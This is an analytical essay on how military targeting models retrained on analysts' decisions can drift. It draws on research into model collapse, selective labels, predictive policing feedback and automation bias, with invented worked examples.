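The other favourable proofs rest on the same kind of assumption. Barzilai and Shamir's main step uses the fact that each batch of generated examples comes from the current model itself, so on average it does not pull the parameters in any particular direction. An analyst's consistent mistakes would pull them in one direction. Seddik and colleagues acknowledge that every model in their framework is unbiased. Xu and colleagues show that even replacing the old data can be safe if the data sets grow faster than in proportion to the number of rounds, but that a substantial bias requires still faster growth. Doubling the data each round, for example, would keep the error in an estimated average to twice that of the first model. A loop that began with 200 labelled people would need more than 100,000 after nine doublings, and no war produces nominations that quickly.

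*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies an error that recurs each time a model is retrained on a mix of its own output and fresh real data. For numerical reasons, a diffusion model has to stop removing noise slightly early, so each image keeps a trace of noise even if the model has learned its training data perfectly. When a fixed share α of every training set is fresh, the loop settles at a mixture of copies of the real data, blurred to different degrees. The average example has gone through 1/α rounds of blurring, which is ten rounds with 10 per cent fresh data and two with 50 per cent.

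The blurring removes fine detail first. With two equal clusters, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, clusters centred at −2 and 2 stay distinct through about eleven times as many rounds as clusters at −0.5 and 0.5. Unless all the training data is fresh, the final mixture still differs from the real data. Khelifa and colleagues' remedy is to shrink the error itself by letting each new model stop a little closer to the end. A targeting loop on sensor data does not blur its inputs in this way, but the same principle would apply to a labelling mistake that recurs in every round. Fresh data would limit how far the mistake spreads, but only correcting it would remove it.

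### Judges outside the loop

Someone who checks generated examples and removes the bad ones acts on repeated errors directly. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, study this for real inputs with machine-made labels. A share p of the labels is wrong. The judge keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. With unlimited data, and with each example kept or discarded independently of the others, the next model becomes perfectly accurate if p is below

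p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

Above p*, the model learns the exact opposite of the truth. Staying below p* means that correct labels outnumber wrong ones after the check. A judge who keeps everything has a p* of 0.5, and one who keeps every correct label and half of the wrong ones has a p* of 0.67.

So an imperfect judge can be good enough, which is encouraging for targeting, where analysts are imperfect judges. But the condition applies to the data as a whole. Suppose 10 per cent of all labels are wrong, but 80 per cent are wrong for one small group that resembles fighters. The second judge easily meets the condition overall, but after its check wrong labels still outnumber correct ones by two to one within that group. A model flexible enough to treat the group separately would learn the wrong answer for it.

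Feng and colleagues tested the idea by training a network to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, a calculation whose answers a computer can check. A model trained on ten million unchecked machine-generated answers, fifty times as many examples as the first model had, did worse than the first. Checking the answers perfectly nearly doubled accuracy. They also had Llama-2, a language model from Meta, summarise news articles. Selecting its summaries with Llama-3, a newer model that writes better summaries, worked about as well as selecting at random. A model that is good at a task may still be poor at judging another model's attempts, particularly if it misses the same errors.

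Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, model a judge who accepts an example when its label is close enough to the one the judge expected. If the judge is slightly biased, the first few rounds still improve the model, because filtering removes random errors. Over more rounds, the model converges on the judge's beliefs, including the mistaken ones. A stricter judge makes the model converge faster but does not change the result it converges to.

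The early gains appeared in an image generator that began with 500 handwritten digits. Over 40 rounds, with a judge trained on 60,000 real images filtering its output, it approached the quality of a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker judges, its quality leveled off early or got worse. The filter also rejected hard-to-generate digits more often than others, which reduced variety.

In this proof, the judge's own fixed beliefs pull the model towards them. Yi and colleagues note that without a judge, more data can limit the accumulation of random error but cannot correct the model. A judge who agrees with whatever the model predicts has the same effect as having no judge. An analyst with automation bias behaves partly like this, so the guarantee weakens as the analyst relies more on the score.

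Some methods don't use an outside judge. In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the model filter its own output by how confident it is. But confidence is a poor guide in some tasks. In the eigenvalue experiment, the network's 50 top-ranked answers included a correct one 60 per cent of the time, but its first-ranked answer was correct only 19 per cent.

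*AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) reported in September 2026 on a study of a related method in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. The study appears to be the published version of FORTIFAI, by Shabgahi and colleagues, since the method and main figure are the same. During training, the method ignores every token to which the model already gives a probability above a set threshold. Models tend to be more confident about their own text than about unseen human text, so the rule mostly removes the influence of generated passages. Models trained this way tolerated 2.3 times as much generated data before they collapsed.

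The method delays collapse but does not identify mistakes. In a targeting model, such a rule would skip an approved case that the model already scored at 0.95, whether the person was a fighter or a misidentified civilian. A misidentification would stop growing, but nothing would correct it. *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, a paper from November 2026, found that its self-trained model became underconfident under a related training method. In a system with a fixed nomination threshold, such as 0.8, that would change how many people score above it.

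Selection can also cause the collapse it is meant to prevent. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider institutions such as hospitals that hold only a partial sample of real data and keep the generated examples that look most like it. They prove that this selection shrinks the variety of the data to nothing, even if developers keep the data from every round, including the original data. Each selected example meets the local standard, and cases outside that standard disappear. In their simulation with bell curves, variety fell quickly at first and then more slowly. They suggest that institutions build a shared reference standard without exchanging raw data, which reduced the loss of variety in their experiments.

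A threshold on a target score selects in a similar way, since it keeps the cases closest to the model's learned pattern for a target. But in Qiao and colleagues' work the model generates the candidates, so each narrowing of the data also narrows the next set of candidates. In a targeting loop, the sensors keep the candidates varied, and mainly the labelled cases narrow.

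## Cases the model never nominates and so never learns from

In the invented district, the 9,800 people who score below the threshold have no labels in the next training set. Suppose the district has 250 fighters and the model nominates 150 of them. The other 100 live at home, rarely phone other fighters and get low scores. Nobody reviews their records or finds out that the model missed them. Retraining on this round's decisions gives the next model no reason to score such people higher.

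### Labels that depend on earlier decisions

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail decisions to illustrate the trouble that selective labels cause. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released that defendant, so released defendants are an unrepresentative group on which to test a prediction model. Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. If doctors send only some patients for the definitive test, accuracy figures from those patients can be misleading.

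In the district, analysts approved 180 of the 200 nominations, so the model appears to be right 90 per cent of the time. It also missed 40 per cent of the fighters, but no record shows that. The bail case is easier in one respect, because a released defendant either comes back to court or doesn't, whatever the judge expected. An analyst's approval is a judgement, so labels in a targeting loop can be wrong as well as missing.

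Statisticians often correct for a skewed sample by weighting it. If one person in ten of some type got a label, each labelled person of that type counts ten times. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard adjustments often fail with selective labels, even when the data record everything that influenced the decision. Weighting fails with a fixed threshold, for example, because there are no labelled people below it to weight.

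As long as the analysts judge people above the threshold correctly, selecting them by score does not bias their labels. But the next model must also score everyone below the threshold, and it can only extrapolate to them from the people above.

### How a retrained model can lock itself in

In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that extrapolation can go as wrong as the model's range allows, even in a world that never changes. In their example, every case is positive and has one feature, which equals −1 for 90 per cent of cases and +1 for the rest. The model multiplies this feature by a weight θ, which can be anywhere between 0 and a ceiling B, and turns the product into a probability. A case gets a label only if the product is at least 0.

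If every case is labelled, the best θ is 0, which gives each case a probability of one half. If developers start with any θ above 0, the −1 cases fall below the threshold and only the +1 cases get labels. The largest possible weight fits those best, so the next model has θ = B, and so does every model after it. With B = 5, these models give the −1 cases, which are 90 per cent of the total, a probability below 1 per cent, although all of them are positive. If developers start at exactly 0, they label every case and θ stays at 0.

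The example is deliberately crude, since a single weight cannot express that every case is positive. It proves that lock-in can happen but does not estimate how often it does.

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy uses the features of the unlabelled cases. For each case, developers state a range within which the true probability must lie, then train the model against the worst case in that range. The trained model stays within a bounded distance of the one they would have obtained with every label, and the bound grows with the share of unlabelled cases and the width of the ranges. In a lending simulation, the method closely matched retraining on complete labels. In the district, 98 per cent of people have no label, so the bound would be of little use unless outside knowledge could narrow the ranges.

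### Learning from known targets and everyone else

Developers can also keep the records of the 9,800 and train on them without labels. This is called learning from positive and unlabelled data, because the only labels are "positive" and any unlabelled case may belong to either class. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that an Israeli intelligence officer described using it to find suspected militants. The method partly suits the problem, because an intelligence service usually has a list of people it believes are fighters but no list of confirmed civilians.

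Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, set out the standard version. Developers train an ordinary model to tell the people on the list from everyone else. Its output g(x) is the probability that a person with features x is on the list. If c is the share of all fighters who are on the list, then

probability that x is a fighter = g(x) / c

The formula holds only if every fighter had the same chance c of being on the list, which Elkan and Noto call the "selected completely at random" assumption. They tested the formula on 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, with a fifth of the positives labeled. The resulting boundary was close to the one from complete labels wherever both classes were common.

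Approved nominations break the assumption, because a fighter's chance of being on the list depends on the previous model's score. Suppose the 200 nominated people, 150 fighters and 50 civilians, share one profile, and the other 9,800 people, including 100 fighters, share another. Suppose also that analysts make no mistakes and approve exactly the 150 nominated fighters. The list then holds 150 of the 250 fighters, so c is 0.6. The table compares this list with a random list of 150 fighters, which would hold 90 of the nominated fighters and 60 of the other fighters.

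| Group | True share of fighters | Estimate from a random list | Estimate from approved nominations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people with the nominated profile | 75% | 75% | 125% |
| 9,800 other people | 1% | 1% | 0% |

The 100 missed fighters disappear from the estimate. The impossible figure of 125 per cent is at least a warning, since Elkan and Noto note that g can never exceed c if the assumption holds. But developers seldom know c. If they estimate it as Elkan and Noto recommend, by averaging g over the people on the list, they get 0.75 and the impossible figure disappears. The method then classifies all 200 people with the nominated profile as fighters, and nobody else. It treats the 50 civilians whom the analysts rejected as fighters not yet on the list. This error comes from storing rejections as if nobody had reviewed them, and the threshold alone would not cause it.

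Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, replace the constant c with a propensity score e(x), the chance that a positive case with features x gets a label. The share of people with a given profile who end up on the list is then e(x) times the true share of fighters among them. Bekker and Davis describe a case close to targeting, the "probabilistic gap", in which positives that resemble negatives are less likely to get a label. Suppose 90 per cent of the people with one profile are fighters and each has an 80 per cent chance of a label, while 20 per cent of those with another profile are fighters and each has a 10 per cent chance. The shares on the list are 72 and 2 per cent, so a true ratio of 4.5 to 1 becomes 36 to 1 on the list.

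Bekker and Davis also prove that, in this case, the list still ranks the profiles in the right order as long as the chance of a label rises steadily with the true probability. A nomination threshold meets that condition poorly. Every profile below it has no chance of a label, so the list cannot rank those profiles. The threshold also applies to the old model's estimate, which may already have ranked a profile wrongly.

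Others have tried to repair the method with propensity scores, which estimate each case's chance of being labelled. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) reports better results from estimating these scores than from assuming that the labelled cases were chosen at random, and *PUe* (2026) weights each labelled case by the inverse of its estimated chance of selection. Developers of a targeting system have an advantage here because they set the threshold and can log every score the model gives. However, propensity scores cannot supply the missing examples of fighters who had no chance of being labelled.

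### Predictive policing

Researchers have studied this kind of loop most closely in policing. Some police departments use software to forecast where crime will happen, send patrols there, and add what the patrols find to the data for the next forecast. A patrolled area corresponds roughly to a nominated person, and crime in an area without patrols may never enter the data.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied drug crime in Oakland, California. Police records omit crimes the police missed, so Lum and Isaac combined a synthetic population matching the city's demographics with a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere.

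Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of such software, on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal. This reproduced a bias already in the records, with no feedback involved. To test for feedback, they assumed that officers would observe 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra incidents back in. The algorithm's estimates of crime became steadily more concentrated in the places it had already flagged. Because the 20 per cent was an assumption, the simulation shows the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its real size.

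PredPol objected to the study's use of drug crime. Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* quotes the company as saying it does not predict drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that the study used drug crime because a health survey offered an outside comparison. She added that the loop does not depend on biased records at the start, because even representative data become unrepresentative if patrols find additional crime wherever the algorithm sends them.

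In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out how far such a loop goes, using a model with one officer, two areas, and an urn whose red and black balls represent the recorded crimes in each area. Every day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and the officer goes to the area that colour represents. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of the same colour.

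When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of red balls is random, and its distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn started with. So the system never learns that the rates are equal. When the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, the officer eventually goes only to the area with the higher rate. A visit there is slightly more likely to add a ball, and each added ball makes further visits more likely.

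Ensign and colleagues then used Lum and Isaac's estimates for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. Allocating police by the true rates would send 56.7 per cent of them to the first area, but the urn model sent all of them there. Including crimes that residents report reduces the error, because residents call the police whether or not a patrol is there. With equal weight on reported and discovered crimes, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first area about 60 per cent of the police. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful.

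Intelligence that analysts collect without regard to the model's score could serve the same purpose in targeting. A captured membership list is as likely to include a fighter the model scored at 0.2 as one it scored at 0.9. The more of this intelligence each training set contains, the less the loop should drift.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often the police visit an area. If patrols go to one area 90 per cent of the time, developers drop 90 per cent of the crimes found there and only 10 per cent of those found in the other area. In simulations with this correction, the urn settled near the true rates, and PredPol's algorithm also fluctuated around the right answer, though noisily. The correction works because officers still visit both areas at least occasionally. A targeting system with a fixed threshold gets no comparable data on people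 below it unless somebody also reviews a few of them.

The urn is also simpler than a targeting model because its two areas share nothing. A targeting model uses the same parameters for everyone, so approvals near the threshold can raise the scores of similar people just below it, and rejections can lower them. The boundary can therefore move outwards from round to round, but it is unlikely to reach a separate group of fighters whose records look nothing like those of anyone the model has nominated.

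There is less evidence from the field. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with twenty boxes, each 500 feet by 500 feet, without knowing whether the algorithm or a police analyst had chosen them. The proportions of arrests by ethnic group did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days.

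Police made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts' boxes, but more crime also occurred there, so arrests per crime were similar or lower. The rate was 5.6 per cent in the algorithm's boxes and 7.0 per cent in the analysts' boxes in North Hollywood, 10.7 and 10.3 in Southwest, and 8.5 and 14.9 in Foothill, where the difference was significant.

This is good evidence that one system did not skew arrests, but weaker evidence about feedback loops. The algorithm learned from burglaries and car thefts, which victims mostly report themselves, so the patrols' discoveries barely entered its data. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if developers switch to arrests or discretionary crimes, or add personal information. A targeting loop resembles those cases because it learns from its users' own decisions about individuals.

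A later simulation of Baltimore, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), again found that feedback concentrated patrols in some areas. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than the older practice of sending patrols to known hotspots, but in most scenarios it amplified bias faster. The results went against the common assumption that such systems are biased specifically against Black neighbourhoods. The hotspot comparison is relevant to targeting because analysts without a model also look where they found fighters before.

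### Filters that match a narrow reference

In policing, the system's choices determine what data people collect, whereas in the loops that Qiao and colleagues study, a filter selects from examples a model has generated. Their image experiments show when this filtering does more harm than selecting at random.

One experiment started with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the model generated four times as many images as needed, a filter kept a quarter of them, and the next model trained on a sample from all the images kept so far. The real photographs were not added to this pool and served only as references for the filters. When the reference contained only aeroplanes and the filter kept images close to its average, the share of images from the other nine classes quickly fell.

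In a broader test, Qiao and colleagues split the real images very unevenly among ten institutions, so that each had a skewed reference. They repeated the test with photographs of celebrities' faces. The table gives the results after ten rounds. A lower distance from real images is better, as is a higher variety score, which measures how much of the range of real images the generated ones cover.

| How the filter chose | CIFAR-10: distance | CIFAR-10: variety | Faces: distance | Faces: variety |
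|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 106 | 0.48 | 96 | 0.28 |
| Closest to the reference's average | 116 | 0.35 | 87 | 0.46 |
| Best match to the reference's spread | 115 | 0.47 | 92 | 0.51 |
| Scores from all ten institutions | 71 | 0.58 | 69 | 0.71 |

On CIFAR-10, both filters that used a single skewed reference ended further from real images than random selection did. Filtering helped when the institutions' references were evenly mixed. It also helped with faces despite the skew. Qiao and colleagues suggest this is because faces are so alike that a biased sample still conveys their basic features.

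In a targeting loop, the previous model filters new cases by comparing them with the data its developers trained it on. Narrow training data may do little harm if most real targets look alike, as tanks of one type do. Fighters without uniforms vary much more, so a model trained on one kind would tend to pass over the others.

### The errors that stay out of sight

Fighters who look like civilians score below the threshold, so their records are never labelled. The same is true of civilians who score just below it, perhaps at 0.75. Their records would have been useful "not a target" examples because they are so close to the boundary. How much this matters depends on what developers do with the unlabelled records.

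Suppose developers label all 9,800 people the model did not nominate "not a target". Only 100 of those labels, about 1 per cent, are wrong, and the rest give the next model plenty of ordinary civilians to learn from. But every wrong label falls on a fighter who looks like a civilian, so the next model learns more firmly to pass over such people. If the original training set included fighters of this kind, its labels will counteract the new ones, as long as developers keep that data instead of replacing it.

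Suppose instead that they leave the 9,800 out. The analysts judged nine in ten people in the new training set to be targets, whereas one in forty people in the district is a target, so the next model may score ordinary civilians too high. Analysts can reject those civilians when the model nominates them. But nobody reviews the people the model scores too low, so missed fighters can build up unnoticed.

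Selection does not by itself add false positives from round to round, because it attaches no "target" label to anyone. A model that recognizes fewer of the less typical fighters each round would tend to nominate fewer kinds of people. Selection could still harm civilians indirectly if a commander who knows that many fighters remain at large lowers the threshold to find them, since the system would then nominate more civilians. The effect on the next model depends on whether analysts reject those civilians or approve them by mistake.

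## What analysts' approvals and rejections teach the next model

An analyst reviews everyone who scores above the threshold, and the analyst's verdict becomes a label in the next training set. The approval step is therefore a second filter after the threshold. What the next model learns from it depends on how good the verdicts are and whether anyone keeps a record of the rejections.

### Why a rejection is worth keeping

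Training compares the model's score for each example with the label, which is 1 for "target" and 0 for "not a target". Under the usual training rule for models that output a probability, each example pushes the score in proportion to the gap between the two. An ordinary civilian whom the model scored at 0.02 leaves a gap of 0.02 and changes almost nothing. A look-alike whom the model scored at 0.85 and an analyst rejected leaves a gap of 0.85, so the push is more than forty times as strong, and it comes on the kind of example the model gets wrong.

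The effect of this push depends on what the records contain. Suppose the model nominates migrant workers because they use prepaid phones, but the workers also travel to the same farms every morning and the fighters don't. After enough rejections, the model can learn to combine the phone and the journey, and the scores of workers and fighters move apart. If nothing in the records separates them, training can only lower everyone's score towards the true share of fighters among them, which is still better than a score that is far too high.

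The new information in an approval or rejection comes from the analyst, who may have watched drone video or heard a call that the model's features don't include. An analyst who sees only the model's display has little to add.

An analyst who rejects a nomination also supplies the correct label, whereas the judge in Feng and colleagues' experiments on filtered synthetic data could only discard a wrong one. Developers who throw rejections away lose these corrections.

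### A loop that stores every decision

In an invented example, a model gives everyone in a group the same score s because their recorded features are identical. One in five is a real target, and the rest are civilians. Analysts approve real targets 95 per cent of the time and civilians with probability 0.05 + b·s, where 0.05 is the rate at which they would wrongly approve civilians without the model and b is how strongly the score influences them. At b = 0 the score has no effect, while at b = 0.9 they approve almost every civilian whose score is close to 1.

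Suppose the model nominates the whole group in every round. Developers store every approval as "target" and every rejection as "not a target", discard the old data, and train a model that reproduces the share of "target" labels exactly. The next score is then

0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × (0.05 + b·s) = 0.23 + 0.8·b·s

The first model scores the group at 0.6, three times the true figure of 0.20.

| Pull of the machine, b | Score after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | Settles near | Civilians approved by then |
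|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 79% |

The score always settles at 0.23 / (1 − 0.8b), which rises slowly at first and then steeply as b increases. With b at 0.5, analysts wrongly approve many civilians, but the loop still removes more than half of the first model's error. With b at 0.9, the loop makes the error worse. A group's score that starts at 0.6 becomes more accurate if b is below about 0.77 and less accurate if b is above it. Even with b at 0, the score stays slightly too high, because among every 100 people the analysts wrongly approve four civilians and wrongly reject only one target.

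Once the score has settled at 0.82, analysts approve 82 of every 100 people in the group, and 63 of those 82 are civilians. The model's scores match the stored decisions exactly, so a developer who compared the two would find nothing wrong.

When there is a nomination threshold, a moderate difference in b can determine whether a group stays on the list. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. If b is 0.5, the group's score falls to 0.47 after one round, so the group drops off the list and the loop collects no more labels on it. If b is 0.9, the group never leaves the list.

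Here too, keeping the old data only delays the outcome. If the original data contain as many people from this group as each later round does, and b is 0.9, the score after five rounds is 0.68 instead of 0.78, but it still approaches 0.82.

### When only the approvals survive

Now suppose developers store the approvals and delete the rejections. With s at 0.6 and b at 0.5, analysts looking at 100 people from the group approve 19 of the 20 targets and 28 of the 80 civilians. The next training set contains 47 people from the group, all labelled "target", and 28 of those labels are wrong. The 52 civilians whom the analysts correctly rejected are missing. If nobody else in the training set has the same features, every example with those features is labelled "target", and the next model's score for the group goes to 1.

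Even flawless analysts would not prevent this. They would approve exactly the 20 real targets, and every stored label would be correct, but the group would still contain only "targets".

Old data soften the effect. Suppose the original training set held 100 people from the group, 60 of them labelled "target", which is why the first model gave a score of 0.6. Each round adds the decisions on 100 new people, all of whom the model nominates. After five rounds the scores are:

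| Analysts | All decisions stored | Approvals only |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| b = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| b = 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

The model ends up worse when flawless analysts' rejections are lost than when heavily biased analysts' rejections are kept. The inflated score then leads any analyst with automation bias to approve more of the group's civilians. When the score is 1 and b is 0.5, analysts approve 55 per cent of them, compared with the 24 per cent they would approve if developers had kept every decision.

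These figures assume that no other "not a target" examples resemble the group. Developers who label everyone without an approval "not a target" would include the rejected people by accident, but would also mislabel the fighters the model missed. A simpler model that treats similar people alike would also lower the score somewhat.

The nearest research on training from approvals alone concerns image generators. Services such as Midjourney show several versions of a picture, users pick the one they like, and some public data sets contain only the picked versions. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse what happens when each new model trains on such choices and never sees the pictures that users passed over. They describe the users' taste by a reward r(x) for each picture x. If users choose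 among many candidates, the next model produces x with probability

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)) / (the average of exp(r) over the current model's output)

The advantage compounds with each round. If exp(r) is 1.5 times as large for one style as for another and the two start with equal shares, the preferred style makes up 98 per cent of the output after ten rounds. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward rises to the highest reward found in the first model's output, and that all variation in reward disappears.

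One experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round a model generated 50,000 images, and simulated choices kept 2,500 of them. When the choices favoured images that a classifier labelled as aeroplanes, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. In another run the choices favoured the images the classifier was most confident about, regardless of class. The proportions of the classes still diverged, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Analysts who readily approve confident-looking nominations could similarly favour whichever kind of target the model already identifies most confidently.

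Mixing in real images, so that the chosen images made up a third of the training data, kept the classes roughly even. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), which also uses CIFAR-10, finds that a limited amount of real data does not stop the drift when someone deliberately corrupts the choices. Analysts who consistently mistake one kind of civilian for fighters also bias the labels in one direction, though unintentionally.

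As with the filters that Qiao and colleagues studied, the comparison is loose because sensors in a targeting loop keep the candidates varied. Only the part of the analysts' record that developers decide to retain becomes narrower.

### How strong the pull is

The behavior of the recurrence depends on b, but nobody has published a measurement of b for analysts who approve real targets. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people identify aircraft with the help of an adviser.

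Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify an aeroplane as their own military's or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wing tips. After five practice rounds, they faced ten scenarios with partly hidden aircraft and time limits of 7 or 10 seconds. They answered, then usually received advice, which they could follow or ignore. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

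Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of cases where they received advice. With an AI adviser, the predicted rate of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for people with a modest amount and 16 per cent for people with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to increase reliance, while more seems to reduce it. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised the switching rate by less than 2 percentage points. These rates include both good and bad advice, so they measure the influence of advice in general, not only automation bias.

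A newer study, *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separates the two. It compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis covers the easier scenarios, where a careful participant could check the AI's advice against a guide.

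| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures allow for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to accept a wrong recommendation. They also paid more attention to how reliable the adviser was said to be, switching in 8.5 per cent of cases when it had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it had not. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference, but they did not test this, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier.

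If wrong advice counts as a score of 0.6, the adjusted rates translate roughly into a b of 0.14 for the cadets and 0.30 for the public in the recurrence. The group's score would then settle at 0.26 or 0.30, not far above the truth. On this evidence, a loop that stores rejections would largely correct itself.

Working conditions could push b well above these values. The participants gave an answer before they saw any advice, whereas an analyst typically first sees a person when the system nominates them. The participants could also check the aircraft against a guide, and no such guide exists for telling a fighter without a uniform from a farm worker. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors with an aid whose accuracy is constantly high than with one whose accuracy varies. If a model is right about most nominations, analysts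 may therefore trust it too much on look-alikes.

Pressure from above also matters. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, from March 2026, a former senior US military official says planners work through their target list in about two weeks of fighting and then demand more targets quickly. Reports of very short reviews in Gaza, if accurate, would be further evidence of this pressure. Kahn and colleagues add that standing orders could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case b would be high even if no individual analyst were prone to automation bias.

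People also err by rejecting a machine that is right. In 1988 the Aegis combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode it and shot the aircraft down. In a retraining loop, this error would more often mean rejecting real targets, which adds wrong "not a target" labels. If analysts in the invented group approved only half of the real targets and b were 0, the next score would be 0.14, below the true 0.20. The 44 per cent in the cadets' results is weak evidence of how often this would happen, because Kahn and colleagues could not distinguish the cadets' distrust of the AI from confidence in their own first answers.

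### Loops in image labelling

Analysts who copy the model turn its output into labels, and Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied that process directly. Their inputs, like those of a targeting loop, are always real. Each round adds m new examples with human labels and k new examples that the current model labelled, and developers keep all the earlier data. Taori and Hashimoto track a statistic such as the share of images that the model labels "female". If training alone shifts this statistic by at most δ, and the shift does not grow as the data set does, the total shift after any number of rounds is at most

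(m + k)/m × δ

The limit is 5δ if the model labels 80 per cent of the new examples and 2δ if it labels half. Without any human labels, there is no limit.

The size of δ depends on how a model labels cases it cannot tell apart. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of women in hospitals, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the picture to show which is which. A model that always gives the more likely answer labels them all nurses, so each batch of labels it adds raises the nurses' share of the data. If a model instead answers "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time, it mislabels individuals at least as often but preserves the proportions.

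In their experiments, the loop was harmless in one task and severe in another. On a set of small images, half of which showed dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds with 80 per cent model-made labels, and overall accuracy improved as the data set grew. In the other task, describing scenes in photographs, the first model predicted "female" 90 per cent of the time for activities where 70 per cent of the people in the data had that label. After 16 rounds, the retrained model did so 97 per cent of the time, or 95 per cent when humans labelled half of the new images. In categories where most people had the label "male", predictions shifted towards "male".

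So the loop mostly magnified an exaggeration that was already in the first model. In the scene task δ was about 20 percentage points, and five times that is 100, so the bound puts no real limit on the drift. A first targeting model that too often treats a prepaid phone as a sign of a fighter would therefore be a poor candidate for retraining on decisions that rely on its score, even if humans made half of those decisions independently.

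### Loops in hospital models

The nearest simulations of a human who partly trusts a model's false alarms come from medicine. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used the records of about 31,000 intensive-care patients, around 10 per cent of whom died. In its scenario, a model predicts that a patient will die, and a clinician may believe it. If the clinician believes a false prediction, the patient receives palliative care instead of treatment and dies. The prediction then appears correct in the patient's record, and the next model trains on that record.

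The researchers simulated this by changing the label of each false alarm to "died" with a probability equal to the clinician's trust. They then updated the model year by year, resetting its threshold each time to keep false alarms at 20 per cent according to the corrupted records. When clinicians trusted the model completely, the real rate of false alarms grew with every update. It grew more slowly when trust was lower, down to the minimum they tested of 0.5. The clinicians' error rate made much less difference than the model's.

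Adam and colleagues also had the simulated clinicians rely on the model less as its false alarms increased. This restrained one type of model but not a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The random forest's threshold kept rising, which made it look better on the original patients, so the clinicians trusted it more even though those were the wrong cases to judge it by.

The usual measure of quality, how well a model ranks patients who died above patients who survived, did not reveal the problem. In a simple model, it stayed steady while false alarms climbed, because all the scores had shifted together. A targeting model with the same problem would still rank likelier fighters above less likely ones while nominating more and more civilians. A mortality model that developers never updated did worse than one updated with clean labels but better than one updated with contaminated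 labels.

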